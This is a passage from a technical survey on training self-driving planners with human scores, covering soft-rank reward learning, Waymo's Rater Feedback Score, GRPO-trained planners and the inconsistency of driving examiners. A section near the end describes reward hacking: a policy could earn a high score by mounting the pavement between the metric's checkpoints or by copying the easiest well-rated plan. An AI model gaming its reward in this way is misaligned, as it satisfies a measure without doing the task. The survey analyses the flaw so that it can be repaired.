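Ordinary ranks are awkward to train on because they change in jumps. A small increase in a drive's return usually leaves its rank the same, so the rank gives no information about which way to adjust the network. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change smoothly. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and one setting of the soft version gives 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

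The proof that R4 accepts exactly the reward models that put the graded drives in the right order depends on three assumptions:

- The person has a fixed reward in mind and grades without noise, so that each grade covers its own range of returns and no drive ends up in the wrong one.
- The reward network is capable of representing that reward.
- The soft ranks equal the true ranks.

A version of the proof relaxes the last assumption. It works if every soft rank is within about 0.45 of the true rank when there are three grades, or within about 0.29 when there are 12. In practice, suitable settings make the soft ranks exact in most cases.

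The assumption about noise is the least realistic, because it requires a person who never changes her mind. Kharyal and colleagues analyse what happens without it. If the same drive could receive different grades on different occasions, the expected loss for that drive is

(rank − average grade)² + variance of the grade

The model can't affect the variance, so training moves the rank towards the average grade. The order is still right if better drives get better grades on average. Random slips don't prevent this, but a consistent bias might. If a rater always marks down hard braking, even when it prevents a collision, collecting more of her grades will reinforce the mistake.

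Even with perfect grades, the guarantee covers only the order of the returns. Suppose a crash is graded bad, a slow trip neutral and a quick trip good. Returns of 0, 1 and 2 fit these grades, and so do returns of −1,000,000, 1 and 2. Under the first set, a gamble with equal chances of a quick trip and a crash is worth the same as a slow trip. Under the second, it is worth far less. Nothing in R4 favors either set, so R4 cannot by itself teach a car how much risk to take.

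### Two user studies

White and colleagues tested ratings against comparisons with 20 people who had no experience of the tasks. Seven trained a simulated cheetah to run, seven trained a swimming robot, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order, with a ten-minute break. The clips lasted one or two seconds. The method allows any number of grades, but the participants could use only two.

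The ratings trained the robots about as well as the comparisons, or better. Participants gave 14.0 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants judged more clips a minute when comparing (about 17) than when rating. Comparing took longest for the cheetah, where the two clips often looked very similar.

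White and colleagues criticise comparisons because each one provides only one bit of information, a choice between two answers. A good-or-bad rating also provides at most one bit. The study is therefore evidence for judging clips one at a time, but it does not test whether people benefit from more grades.

There is less evidence on how many grades to use. One of the researchers rated the cheetah on scales of two to eight grades, with three runs per scale, and scales of three to seven grades worked better than those of two or eight. With computer-generated ratings, more grades helped a walking robot, but a four-legged robot did worse with more than three. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to attach a clear meaning to each grade when there are many. That cannot explain the four-legged robot's results, because no person rated it, and they suspect the cause was how they had spaced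 the grades.

Kharyal and colleagues let people choose their own scale. Eight participants rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target (159 clips), a one-legged robot hopping forward (115 clips), or both. They could replay or skip clips, and if a clip was worse than any they had seen, they could add a new grade below the lowest. Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different grades to clips that scored about the same on the simulator's own reward.

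The researchers drew 100 of each person's ratings for a task and used them to train five reward models with R4 and five with White and colleagues' method. They then trained a robot on each model and measured its performance with the simulator's own reward. The hoppers scored an average of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. The arms scored −28 with R4 and −45 with the older method, where a score closer to zero is better. Both differences were statistically significant.

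Five of the eight participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The other three never filled in the survey because the researchers introduced it partway through. Rating was easy for the five who did, at least four of whom had a background in computing, but nobody in the study tried comparisons, so it does not show that rating is easier than comparing.

Neither study involved a car. A simulated arm can miss its target without hurting anyone, and a two-second clip of a hopping robot shows nearly everything that matters. But a rater watching traffic may need to notice a cyclist in the mirror or remember a sign from ten seconds earlier. R4 also learned a separate reward from each person, so it didn't matter if one person gave a 3 where another would give a 7. A driving dataset with many raters needs a shared scale, such as Waymo's 0-to-10 scale.

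### The case for comparing drives

Scorers don't need a scale if they compare two drives instead of rating each one. Knox and colleagues point out that people find it hard to score drives consistently with utility theory, the mathematics of rational choice under uncertainty, but can sometimes easily tell which of two drives is better. A rater whose standards become stricter over an afternoon may still prefer the same drive in a pair, even though she now grades both lower. Comparisons can also separate two drives that would both be graded good. White and colleagues accept this advantage and suggest using ratings for quick early learning and comparisons for refinement.

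Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference in return into a probability of being preferred. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) gives the standard loss for a pair of drives:

loss = −(weight on A × log(probability of A) + weight on B × log(probability of B))

If the person chooses A, the weight on A is 1 and the weight on B is 0. Suppose the model predicts returns of 3 for A and 2 for B, which gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. If she can't decide, researchers can set both weights to one half. The loss is then 0.81, and training can reduce it to 0.69 by making the predicted returns equal.

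Comparisons work best when the drives are alike in everything except the driving. Two planned paths through the same junction are easier to compare than a quiet motorway trip and a city trip in heavy rain. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites a lane-changing system that learned its reward from pairs of short trajectories. The paper's own planner learns a driving style, such as aggressive driving, without a scale or a reward model. The researchers collect human drives in that style, and the planner gets more reward the closer its path stays to the human driver's, both on average and at the end point.

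The standard objection to comparisons is that scorers can't use them to say "A is better than B, but they're both bad!", as White and colleagues put it. Early in training, when every drive is poor, comparisons show which drive is less bad but not how far it is from good driving. White and colleagues warn that the learner may end up with behaviour that is only better than similar alternatives.

A grade lets the scorer say that both drives are bad, but the training methods discard much of this information. R4's loss uses only the order of the grades, so renaming them "good", "very good" and "excellent" would not change it. White and colleagues' method rescales the returns so that the worst drive in the set is always 0 and the best is always 1. In both methods, "bad" comes to mean "worse than the other drives". If all the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to every step's reward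 also leaves the order of the grades and the result of every comparison unchanged, but that amount can decide whether a car gets more reward by arriving or by circling the block.

Grades provide many comparisons at once. A person who sorts 100 drives evenly into three grades has ranked more than 3,300 pairs, whereas 100 direct comparisons rank only 100. Engineers can also read the grades directly, and if every new drive is graded "bad", they know that training is failing.

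*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) uses the grades both to learn a reward and to push the policy away from behaviour with low grades, most strongly from behaviour with the worst grade. With four grades, it treats everything below "very good" as a failure to some degree. That could be a drawback for driving, where the policy has no reason to avoid an ordinary good trip.

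Other researchers have tried to improve comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues cite experiments in which a reward model learned more when people also said how strongly they preferred one behaviour. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lets people compare whole groups of behaviours on one screen, and experts produced 86.7% more preferences this way than by comparing pairs. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) collects number scores in real time and converts each person's scores into comparisons before training the reward model. People keep the convenience of scoring one behaviour at a time, and the model doesn't have to rely on the exact numbers.

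Ordinary comparisons between drives can't determine how large the penalty for a crash should be. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a good drive's return is 7 points higher than a crash's, a rater already has a 99.9% chance of preferring the good drive. A gap of 7 million points raises that chance to practically 100%, and no realistic number of answers would distinguish the two gaps. Researchers have to ask about risk instead, which a clip of a single drive can't show. For example, they could ask whether a person would accept a one-in-a-million chance of a crash to arrive five minutes sooner.

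## How are human scores of real driving used as a reward today?

Waymo published human scores of real driving in 2025, and several research teams have since used them to train driving policies. The scores are part of WOD-E2E, a dataset for *end-to-end* planners, which turn camera images directly into a trajectory. Waymo's raters score possible trajectories from 0 to 10, and a formula called the *Rater Feedback Score* (RFS) extends their scores to unrated trajectories.

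### Three grades for one moment

Xu and colleagues built the dataset from 4,021 recordings of rare situations, each 20 seconds long. They searched Waymo's driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model, then had people review the results. In one batch of about 6.4 million miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, and the reviewers kept about 30% of those. The recordings cover 11 kinds of situation, including roadworks, cyclists losing control, and animals or furniture in the road. A planner gets images from eight cameras, the car's movements over the past four seconds, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It must output the car's path for the next five seconds.

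Raters work through a recording in three steps.

1. They watch it all and choose the *critical moment*, the earliest frame in which they can see the event that calls for a decision.
2. A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 candidate trajectories from that moment. A program groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The raters pick three, at least one of which must be good driving.
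3. They grade each of the three, starting from 10. They take off 2 points for a fault of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency.

A plan in which the car reacts late to a cyclist and then hesitates loses 3 points and scores 7. Deductions add up, and raters can take off more when a plan has several faults.

The standard deduction for a collision is no larger than the one for a slow reaction. If a plan's only fault were hitting a pedestrian, it would score 8, one point more than the plan that reacts late and hesitates. In practice a collision usually involves several faults, and Xu and colleagues regard 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible trajectory, so raters presumably mark dangerous plans down much further, though how much further is up to them.

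The choice of moment may also make the task easier than it looks. Xu and colleagues tell raters to pick a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. The planner's input includes the car's recent movements, so it may already contain part of the answer.

Waymo released the grades for the 479 validation recordings. It keeps the grades for the 1,505 test recordings secret so that it can use them to score other people's planners, and the 2,037 training recordings have no grades. Anyone who wants to use the grades as a reward therefore has about 1,400 graded trajectories from 479 moments. The instructor in the racing game produced 20 times as many labels in an hour, but her labels recorded only whether the car was in its lane.

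### Grading a plan that nobody rated

A planner's trajectory almost never coincides with one of the three that the raters graded. RFS therefore draws a rectangle, called a *trust region*, around the position that each rated trajectory reaches after three seconds and after five. A plan inside the rectangle gets the full grade. These are the largest distances allowed:

| Direction of the error | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
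|---|---|---|
| To either side | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |
| Ahead or behind | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |

The limits apply if the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or faster. They shrink steadily at lower speeds, to half these distances below 1.4 m/s. Outside the rectangle, the score falls off quickly:

excess = the larger of (sideways error / sideways limit) and (lengthwise error / lengthwise limit), minus 1

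score at one time = rating × 0.1^excess

If the excess is negative, the plan is inside the region and the program uses 0 instead. It repeats the calculation for all three rated trajectories, keeps the highest score at each of the two times, and averages those two scores. The program raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose a rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s and has a rating of 10. A planner's trajectory is 1.5 m to the side of it after three seconds but inside its region after five, and the other rated trajectories are too far away to matter. The excess at three seconds is 1.5/1.0 − 1 = 0.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or about 3.16, at three seconds and 10 at five seconds. The average is 6.58, so exceeding the limit by half a metre at three seconds lowers the plan's score by about a third.

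That is the calculation in Xu and colleagues' paper, which uses the rated trajectory that gives the highest score. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the rules page for a 2025 competition on the dataset, says the program uses the closest rated trajectory instead. *NTR* (2026), which presents one of the competing planners, describes it the same way. The two versions can give different scores where trust regions overlap. For example, a plan that is closest to a trajectory rated 6 but also inside the region of one rated 10 scores 6 under the competition page's rule and 10 under the paper's.

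The floor means that RFS runs from 4 to 10. A plan that copies a trajectory rated 1 scores 4, and so does a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories. The worst plan therefore scores only 6 points below the best, so the formula does little to discourage risk. If a planner can't determine whether a gap is clear, and going for it is equally likely to score 10 or 4, the expected score is 7, the same as for a cautious plan that is certain to score 7.

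The lengthwise limits are also generous because Waymo allowed for how poorly cameras measure depth. If the best-rated trajectory stops in front of a crossing, a plan that ends 7 m past that point can still get full marks at the five-second check.

Xu and colleagues tested whether better planners get a higher RFS. They started with a simple planner that scored 7.14 on an internal test and made three changes that should have improved its driving. Training it on the rare situations raised the score to 7.22, adding cameras raised it to 7.30, and choosing among several sampled plans raised it to 7.39. Across 19 planners submitted to Waymo, RFS was only mildly related to the older measure, the average distance from the recorded path. Some planners stayed close to that path but had a low RFS.

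### How Poutine practised on the grades

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used RFS as a reward and came first in Waymo's competition. Poutine is a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that writes its planned path as text. It first learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's rare situations, then by reinforcement learning on the 479 rated moments.

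They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that became popular for training language models to reason. For each moment, the policy proposes a group of plans, eight in Poutine's case. They differ because the policy picks its output partly at random. The program computes each plan's reward and compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (plan's reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

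Suppose four plans score 10, 8, 6 and 4. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the two better plans more likely and the two worse ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the policy, and it penalises the policy for drifting far from the version trained by imitation.

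The instructors who trained robots with COACH had to judge for themselves whether an action was better than usual. GRPO instead compares each plan's score with the average for its group. All the plans in a group are for the same scene, so a plan isn't penalised because the scene is hard. But the policy only learns from a group if its scores differ. If all eight plans score the minimum of 4, every advantage is 0. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 8.03, 8.01, 7.99 and 7.97 produce the same advantages as 10, 8, 6 and 4, even though no rater could tell the first four plans apart.

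Poutine had no reward model. The formula can grade any plan, but only for moments that people rated. This setup does avoid the problem of the car that never arrives, because each five-second plan gets one score and the policy can't collect more reward by taking longer.

Rowe and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps, which took 12 hours on four graphics processors. Their reward was RFS plus a reward for writing the path in the right format. With at least 32 plans per step, the policy produced more than 130 plans for every rated moment, and the program graded them all against the same three trajectories. Poutine's score on the hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99. In a separate experiment, Rowe and colleagues trained on 416 of the rated moments and kept 63 for testing, and the score on those 63 also rose.

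### How much did the human grades help?

A gain of 0.08 is small on a scale from 4 to 10. Raising the score of one scene in 75 from 4 to 10 would increase the average by the same amount. Waymo's simple planner gained as much from extra cameras. Rowe and colleagues also report only one test score for each version, so part of the difference could come from chance in training.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning works particularly well when the reward matches the measure used for testing. They compare Poutine with AutoVLA, another vision-language planner, which was also trained with GRPO but was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. They say AutoVLA gained less, mainly because of its reward.

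The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two planners differ in too many other ways. Poutine scored 7.99 on the hidden test and AutoVLA scored 7.56. But Poutine had already reached 7.91 by imitation, so more than four-fifths of the gap existed before it was trained on any human scores. The planners had also learned from different recordings, with different written explanations of the driving.

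A later experiment makes the reward look even less important for AutoVLA. In *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained AutoVLA and three other planners on Waymo's recordings, then trained each further with a reward based on RFS. AutoVLA's score on 100 held-out recordings rose from 6.74 to 6.79. The other three gained 0.09, 0.15 and 0.32, so the same kind of reward can evidently help one planner much more than another.

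*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence in favour of human grades. Its planner first outputs a decision, such as "decelerate" or "turn left", and then a path. The planner scored 7.893 after imitation learning and 8.009 after further training on the 479 rated moments with RFS as the only reward. Only the reinforcement learning had changed, so this gain of 0.116 is easier to interpret than the gap between Poutine and AutoVLA.

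Two additional rewards brought the score to 8.060. One was for stating the same decision as the recorded driver, and the other was for a path that carried out the stated decision. With RFS alone, the path matched the decision 88.5% of the time, slightly less often than before the training. With all three rewards, it matched 98.8% of the time. On a hand-picked set of especially difficult scenes, RFS alone lowered the score from 7.19 to 7.15, while all three rewards together raised it to 7.25.

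The way Zheng and colleagues distributed the rewards mattered about as much as their choice of rewards. Ordinary GRPO gives every word of the output the same advantage, so a good path can reinforce a wrongly stated decision. With all three rewards, ordinary GRPO raised the score to 7.978. Zheng and colleagues then calculated separate advantages for the decision and the path, which added the remaining 0.08.

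No test has trained the same planner on the same 479 moments with a reward for staying close to the recorded path, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the raters and how much from extra practice on unusual scenes. Like the racing-game experiment, all these studies measure success with the reward they trained on or a similar one.

### The best scores of 2026

Waymo held no competition in 2026 but kept the leaderboard open, according to its *Challenges* page. Teams can submit to the hidden test at most six times every 30 days, which limits how much they can tune a planner to it.

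The highest published score is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in images and text and outputs actions. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 with a planner that used no reinforcement learning.

| Planner | Hidden-test RFS | How it used the human grades |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine, by Rowe and colleagues | 7.99 | As the reward in GRPO |
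| DriveMA, larger version, by Zheng and colleagues | 8.079 | As one of three rewards in a modified GRPO |
| GGDriver, by Sun and colleagues | 8.110 | To train a network that picks the best of 64 plans |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with a controller, by Seo and Joa | 8.135 | To train a small controller, with the planner itself unchanged |

Seo and Joa started from Alpamayo 1.5, a planner that writes out its reasoning and then forms a trajectory in ten small steps. The reasoning is sometimes wrong, and even when it reads well, it can influence the trajectory too much. Their controller sets how strongly the reasoning influences the trajectory at each step.

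To train the controller, they used 120 of the rated moments. At each step they tried every available strength, let the planner finish, and computed the RFS of the result. Alpamayo produces the same plan every time if it starts from the same random numbers, so this gives the exact value of each choice, which an ordinary reinforcement learner has to estimate. On the other 358 moments, the controller scored 8.303, compared with 8.249 for a GRPO-style learner making the same choices. The planner scored 8.236 without a controller, so the human grades added only 0.067 to the best system's score.

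GGDriver proposes 64 trajectories, and a second network scores each one and selects the best. The scoring network learned to predict RFS, as a reward model for these grades would, although Sun and colleagues say that their planner has no reward model. They use the network to choose among finished plans, not to train the policy. Their reproduction of an earlier planner with the same kind of scoring network scored 7.783. GGDriver improved on that mainly because, before scoring each trajectory, it examines at full resolution the parts of the image that the trajectory would pass through.

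Rowe and colleagues computed the RFS of the paths that the cars actually drove in the validation recordings, and the average was 8.13. The best planner's 8.135 is not directly comparable because it comes from the hidden test, where planners tend to score lower. Before reinforcement learning, Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation recordings and 7.91 on the test. *SWIFT* (2026) reports 8.27 and 8.01 for another planner. The paths that the cars actually drove might score lower on the test as well.

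The 8.13 doesn't measure human skill either, because Waymo's own software was driving in some of the recordings. A good driver can also lose points for taking a path that differs from all three rated ones. In some scenes even the best-rated path has a grade of 8 or less, so no driver can score 10 there.

### Matching the grades without driving well

Lu and colleagues point out two ways a policy can get an undeservedly high RFS. The formula checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a plan could drive onto the pavement at two seconds, return to the road by three, and still score 10. Imitation makes such a plan unlikely at first, but the reward doesn't discourage the policy from drifting towards it.

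The other weakness is that the formula keeps only the best match among the rated trajectories. Suppose the raters gave 10 to a careful manoeuvre around a stopped lorry and 8 to waiting behind it. Waiting is much easier to plan accurately, and it gets 80% of the top score. A policy can get high rewards in the training scenes by copying whichever well-rated trajectory is easiest, without learning why the raters preferred another.

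For training, Lu and colleagues replace the best match with a weighted sum over all the rated trajectories:

weight of a trajectory = exp(τ × its rating) / (sum of exp(τ × rating) over all the rated trajectories)

reward at one time = sum of (weight × rating × closeness)

Closeness is 1 inside the trust region and shrinks outside it as in RFS. The constant τ (tau) determines how strongly the best-rated trajectory dominates, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.3. The weights depend only on the raters' grades, so the policy can't change them by moving its plan. The researchers also check the plan at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds.

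For example, three trajectories that are far apart and rated 10, 8 and 4 get weights of 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10. A plan that follows the one rated 10 then earns 5.8, and a plan that follows the easier one, rated 8, earns 2.6. The easier trajectory therefore earns 44% of the top reward, compared with 80% without the weights.

Lu and colleagues trained the same policy with different versions of the reward, using 338 of the rated recordings. They tested it on another 100, scoring it with Waymo's original formula. Before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 7.696.

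| Reward used in training | Best score on the 100 held-out recordings |
|---|---|
| Original RFS | 7.990 |
| Original RFS, checked every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum (τ = 1), checked at 3 and 5 seconds | 8.147 |
| Weighted sum (τ = 0.3), checked every second | 8.211 |

The complete repair raised the score by 0.22 over the original reward, and nearly all of that gain came from the weighted sum. Checking every second made no difference by itself. The extra checks may still be useful, because the test used the original formula, which would give no credit to a policy that stopped mounting pavements after two seconds. To find out whether the repair worked, researchers would have to grade the whole path or show the plans to people.

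The gain of 0.22 is probably an overestimate, because Lu and colleagues used scores on the same 100 recordings to choose both τ and when to stop training. With checks every second, the score was 8.211 for a τ of 0.3, 8.097 for 0.5 and 8.130 for 1. There is no obvious reason for the score to fall and then rise as τ increases, so differences of about 0.1 may be noise.

The weighted sum can also score a compromise between two good plans above either of them. Suppose two rated trajectories both have a grade of 10 and, after five seconds, pass a box on the road on opposite sides, 3 m apart. A plan that goes straight at the box is 1.5 m from each, inside both trust regions. It earns the full 10 at that time point, while a plan that follows either trajectory exactly earns about 6.1. Original RFS has a milder version of this fault, since it gives all three plans a 10.

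Lu and colleagues also changed how the policy generates plans. They argue that policies trained by imitation propose nearly identical plans, so GRPO has nothing to compare. Their policy takes an *intent* as an extra input, one of eight, such as accelerating, turning left or changing lanes. For each scene it proposes two plans per intent, so every group of 16 contains different manoeuvres. When they built the groups from a single intent instead, the best score was between 7.73 and 7.99, depending on how they chose the intent.

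In one of those single-intent runs, the score on the training recordings kept rising while the score on the held-out recordings fell. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, but it looks more like the policy memorised the 338 training scenes. A policy that had learned to misbehave between the checks would score well on the held-out recordings too, because the test formula misses the same behaviour.

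The policy with intents could also generate good plans before it learned to choose them. Before any reinforcement learning, Lu and colleagues sampled 128 plans per scene across the eight intents and used the raters' grades to pick the best one. The average RFS was 9.14, while four other planners stayed below 8.13 even with 128 attempts. Raters' grades aren't available on the road, so the policy has to choose a plan without them. After all the training, the plans it chose scored 8.211.

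### Other drivers who never react

As with PDMS, the other road users follow their recorded paths, whatever the planner proposes. Raters can step through the recording to see how each candidate trajectory would have fitted that traffic. If a trajectory moves into a gap ahead of a van that sped up in the recording, it appears to end in a collision, though the van's driver might have braked for a car that was signalling. A trajectory that creeps towards a crossing may look safe because the pedestrian in the recording waited, but she may have waited only because the real car was going faster.

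The reward also doesn't penalize a policy that would drift out of position over several plans, because each plan begins where the recorded car was. Xu and colleagues accepted this limitation because simulating the cameras realistically would have taken too much computing power.

Xu and colleagues tested the grades in a simulator where other road users react. They had the simulated car follow the rated trajectories and measured collisions, progress, leaving the road and similar outcomes. They report that the trajectory with the highest RFS was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the trajectory closest to the recorded path. Picking one of three at random would be right about a third of the time. This is good evidence that the raters' judgements still hold when traffic responds. But for a trajectory that raters have graded, RFS is essentially the grade itself,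 so the experiment doesn't test how well the formula grades new plans. It also doesn't test whether a policy trained on RFS drives better.

Seo and Joa come closest to such a test. They used Alpasim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and redraws the camera images from the car's new position. Their controller completed 262 of 300 scenes without causing a collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unchanged planner. But for that experiment they trained the controller to keep its plans close to the recorded path, so the improvement did not come from human grades.

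## How noisy and inconsistent are human scores of driving?

Human scores of driving have four main problems. One person may score the same driving differently at different times, and two people may disagree about it. An instructor who scores during the drive reacts late, so her score is matched to the wrong moment. A rater may also base a score on something the car's sensors didn't record, in which case the car can't learn what the score was for.

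Random mistakes in the scores, spread evenly over the recordings, mostly mean that engineers need more labels, but mistakes concentrated in one kind of situation teach the car something false. Waymo's description of its grading process gives no figure for how often two of its raters agree. Some of the best measurements of scoring consistency come from driving tests, where examiners have been scoring people for decades.

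### Two examiners in one car

In the winter of 1993–94, California tried a new licence test with two examiners in each car. *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Hagge, 1994) reports the results for 480 new drivers at six offices. The examiners scored separately, one from the front seat and one from the back, and swapped seats after every test.

The correlation between examiners' pass-or-fail decisions on the same applicants was 0.84. Across offices, it ranged from 0.66 in San Jose to 0.95 in Westminster. In San Jose, one examiner failed 67% of the applicants and the other failed 56% of the same people.

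These examiners had a week of training and a detailed rubric. They scored each manoeuvre only at places chosen in advance, using standard criteria. On the old test, which was then in use, examiners marked every error they noticed, wherever it happened. Among drivers who made no disqualifying error, the two examiners' error counts correlated at 0.81 on the new test and 0.69 on the old one. The new test was also longer, which makes totals more reliable, but the correlation was still about 0.76 when only half of its manoeuvres were counted. The rubric and training therefore probably account for much of the improvement.

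Two examiners' scores can correlate perfectly even if one always counts five more errors than the other. This is a problem when different raters score different drives, because a strict rater may give a good drive the same score that a lenient rater gives a poor one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of how people judge the look of images, found that raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. People agreed more when they compared pairs of images than when they scored images individually.

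R4's participants had all read the same description of good and bad behaviour, but they chose anywhere from 4 to 12 grades. Kharyal and colleagues warn that one person's numbers may not be comparable with another's. When participants gave different grades to clips with similar simulator rewards, some of the difference may have come from carelessness and some from sound judgement. For example, the instructions asked people to prefer slow, controlled movements, which the simulator's reward may have weighted differently.

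Experts also disagree when marking driving patterns in recorded car journeys. *Annotation of Car Trajectories based on Driving Patterns* (2017) reports 44% agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Combining their annotations raised the figure to about 60%.

### The same driver on another day

Testing the same person twice gives much worse agreement. Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, report on 366 British learners who took the practical test twice within a few days. The second examiner didn't know the first result. Only 64% of the learners got the same result both times. Given the study's pass rates, 52% would have matched by chance.

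Most of this inconsistency probably came from changes in the learners' driving. Baughan and Sexton note that two examiners in the same car agree closely on the result of a British test. But a single serious fault fails the test, and a learner near the required standard makes one only on some days. If she averages one serious fault per test, and her faults occur at random, she has a 37% chance of making none. Two tests would then give her the same result only 53% of the time, even with a perfect examiner.

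Clarke (1995), in *An Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Drive Test*, found signs that changing the examiner can affect scores more than changing the route. Among drivers who took the test twice on the same route with different examiners, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.28. The correlation was 0.51 among drivers who took it on two routes with the same examiner. The study had only 131 drivers, though, and an examiner who remembers the first drive may score the second to match.

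A recorded drive is the same on every viewing, so asking a rater to grade it again a month later would measure only her consistency. Adding these repeat ratings to a driving dataset would take little extra work.

A rater would probably score the same driving differently at different times. In MacGlashan and colleagues' study, online workers praised or criticised the same step by a virtual dog depending on how it had behaved earlier. Kharyal and colleagues expect raters' standards to shift as a robot improves, so when their method collects grades during training, it merges the lowest grades once better behaviour appears.

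Raters can also adjust a score so that it meets a threshold. Applicants in California could make up to 20 errors and still pass. Hagge counted 21 applicants with 19 errors, 18 with 20, and only 5 with 21. He suggests that examiners may have been passing people who had narrowly failed. Waymo's raters could be under similar pressure, because at least one of the three trajectories they grade has to count as good driving. When all the candidates are mediocre, the easiest way to meet that requirement is to score one of them generously.

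### Is a 7 different from an 8?

Song, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *DriveCritic* that the difference between a 7 and an 8 in Waymo's Rater Feedback Score is unclear because there was no public rubric. Xu and colleagues have since published one. Under its standard deductions, one safety fault lowers the score to 8, and a safety fault plus needless braking lowers it to 7.

That answers part of the complaint, but raters still have discretion over extra deductions and must judge whether braking was needless. The same score can also describe very different driving. An 8 may mean that the car broke a traffic law, or that it braked too much and drove too slowly. A planner's score is even harder to interpret, because a plan that narrowly fails to match a trajectory rated 10 can also get a 7.

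Song and colleagues avoid numerical scores by asking which of two trajectories is better. To keep the standard consistent, one author labelled all 1,166 pairs in their test set and threw out any that were too ambiguous. Each pair contained the path a human had driven and an alternative. The annotator preferred the human's path in 92% of the pairs that traded off lane keeping against progress, but in only 60% of the pairs that differed in progress alone.

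Only a second judgment of the same pair, by the same annotator or another, can show that it is ambiguous. Song and colleagues take the 60% as a sign of real ambiguity, but every pair came from a different comparison, so the human may have been clearly right in 60% of them and clearly wrong in the rest.

A later check supports their view. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote DriveCritic, reviewed the same pairs for *DriveJudge* and removed 304 of them, about a quarter, because neither trajectory was clearly better. Typically both were safe, and one car crept forward while the other stood still. These pairs had already passed an earlier check for ambiguity.

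Removing the cases where raters disagree makes the test of a scoring program fairer, but it also makes human judgement look more consistent than it is. A car in traffic will still face such cases, for example when it has to choose between creeping forward and standing still.

### Errors that shrink the reward

Suppose an instructor labels each frame +1 if the car is in its lane and −1 if it isn't, but each label has a probability p of being flipped by mistake. A reward model that minimises squared error learns the average label:

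average label in the lane = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

average label outside it = −(1 − 2p)

The learned reward is therefore the true reward multiplied by 1 − 2p. As long as p is below one half and the same everywhere, good frames still score higher than bad ones, and the best policy doesn't change.

Wrong labels become a problem when the error rate, p, varies. For example, the instructor might get 5% of labels wrong by day and 40% wrong at dusk, when the lane markings are hard to see.

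| | By day | At dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 5% | 40% |
| Learned reward in the lane | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Learned reward outside the lane | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Cost of each frame outside the lane | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Staying in the lane still scores higher in both conditions, so a car with no other goal would try to do so, but real cars have other goals. If leaving the lane to pass slow traffic gains 1 point a frame for progress, the car stays in its lane by day, because leaving loses 1.8 points. At dusk leaving loses only 0.4, so the car pulls out. Training on these labels has made the car give less weight to staying in its lane when visibility is poor, which is when drivers should take more care.

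The dusk reward is also harder to learn. Estimating it with the same relative precision takes about 100 times as many labels as estimating the daytime reward, and most datasets contain less driving at dusk.

Repeated labels can reveal the problem. If an instructor labels the same frames twice and her mistakes are independent, the two labels agree with probability

A = (1 − p)² + p²

and the shrinking factor is √(2A − 1). She would agree with herself on 90.5% of the daytime frames and 52% of the dusk frames, giving factors of 0.9 and 0.2. Engineers could then divide each learned reward by the factor for its conditions. This doesn't work for mistakes she makes every time. If she always takes a repaired crack in the road for a lane marking, her two labels will agree perfectly.

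Experiments with noisy grades have mostly tested the easier case of random errors. Kharyal and colleagues trained R4 to balance a simulated double pendulum after randomly moving a share of the grades up or down by one step. With 80% of the grades moved, R4 did about as well as White and colleagues' older method did with 10% moved. But every clip was equally likely to get a wrong grade, and no grade was wrong by more than one step, so the test didn't cover errors that vary with conditions, such as between day and dusk.

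### Half a second late

An instructor who scores live needs time to notice a change, decide and press a key. If this takes her half a second and the car records ten frames a second, the first five frames after every change get the old label. So five frames are labelled good after the car leaves its lane, and five are labelled bad after it returns.

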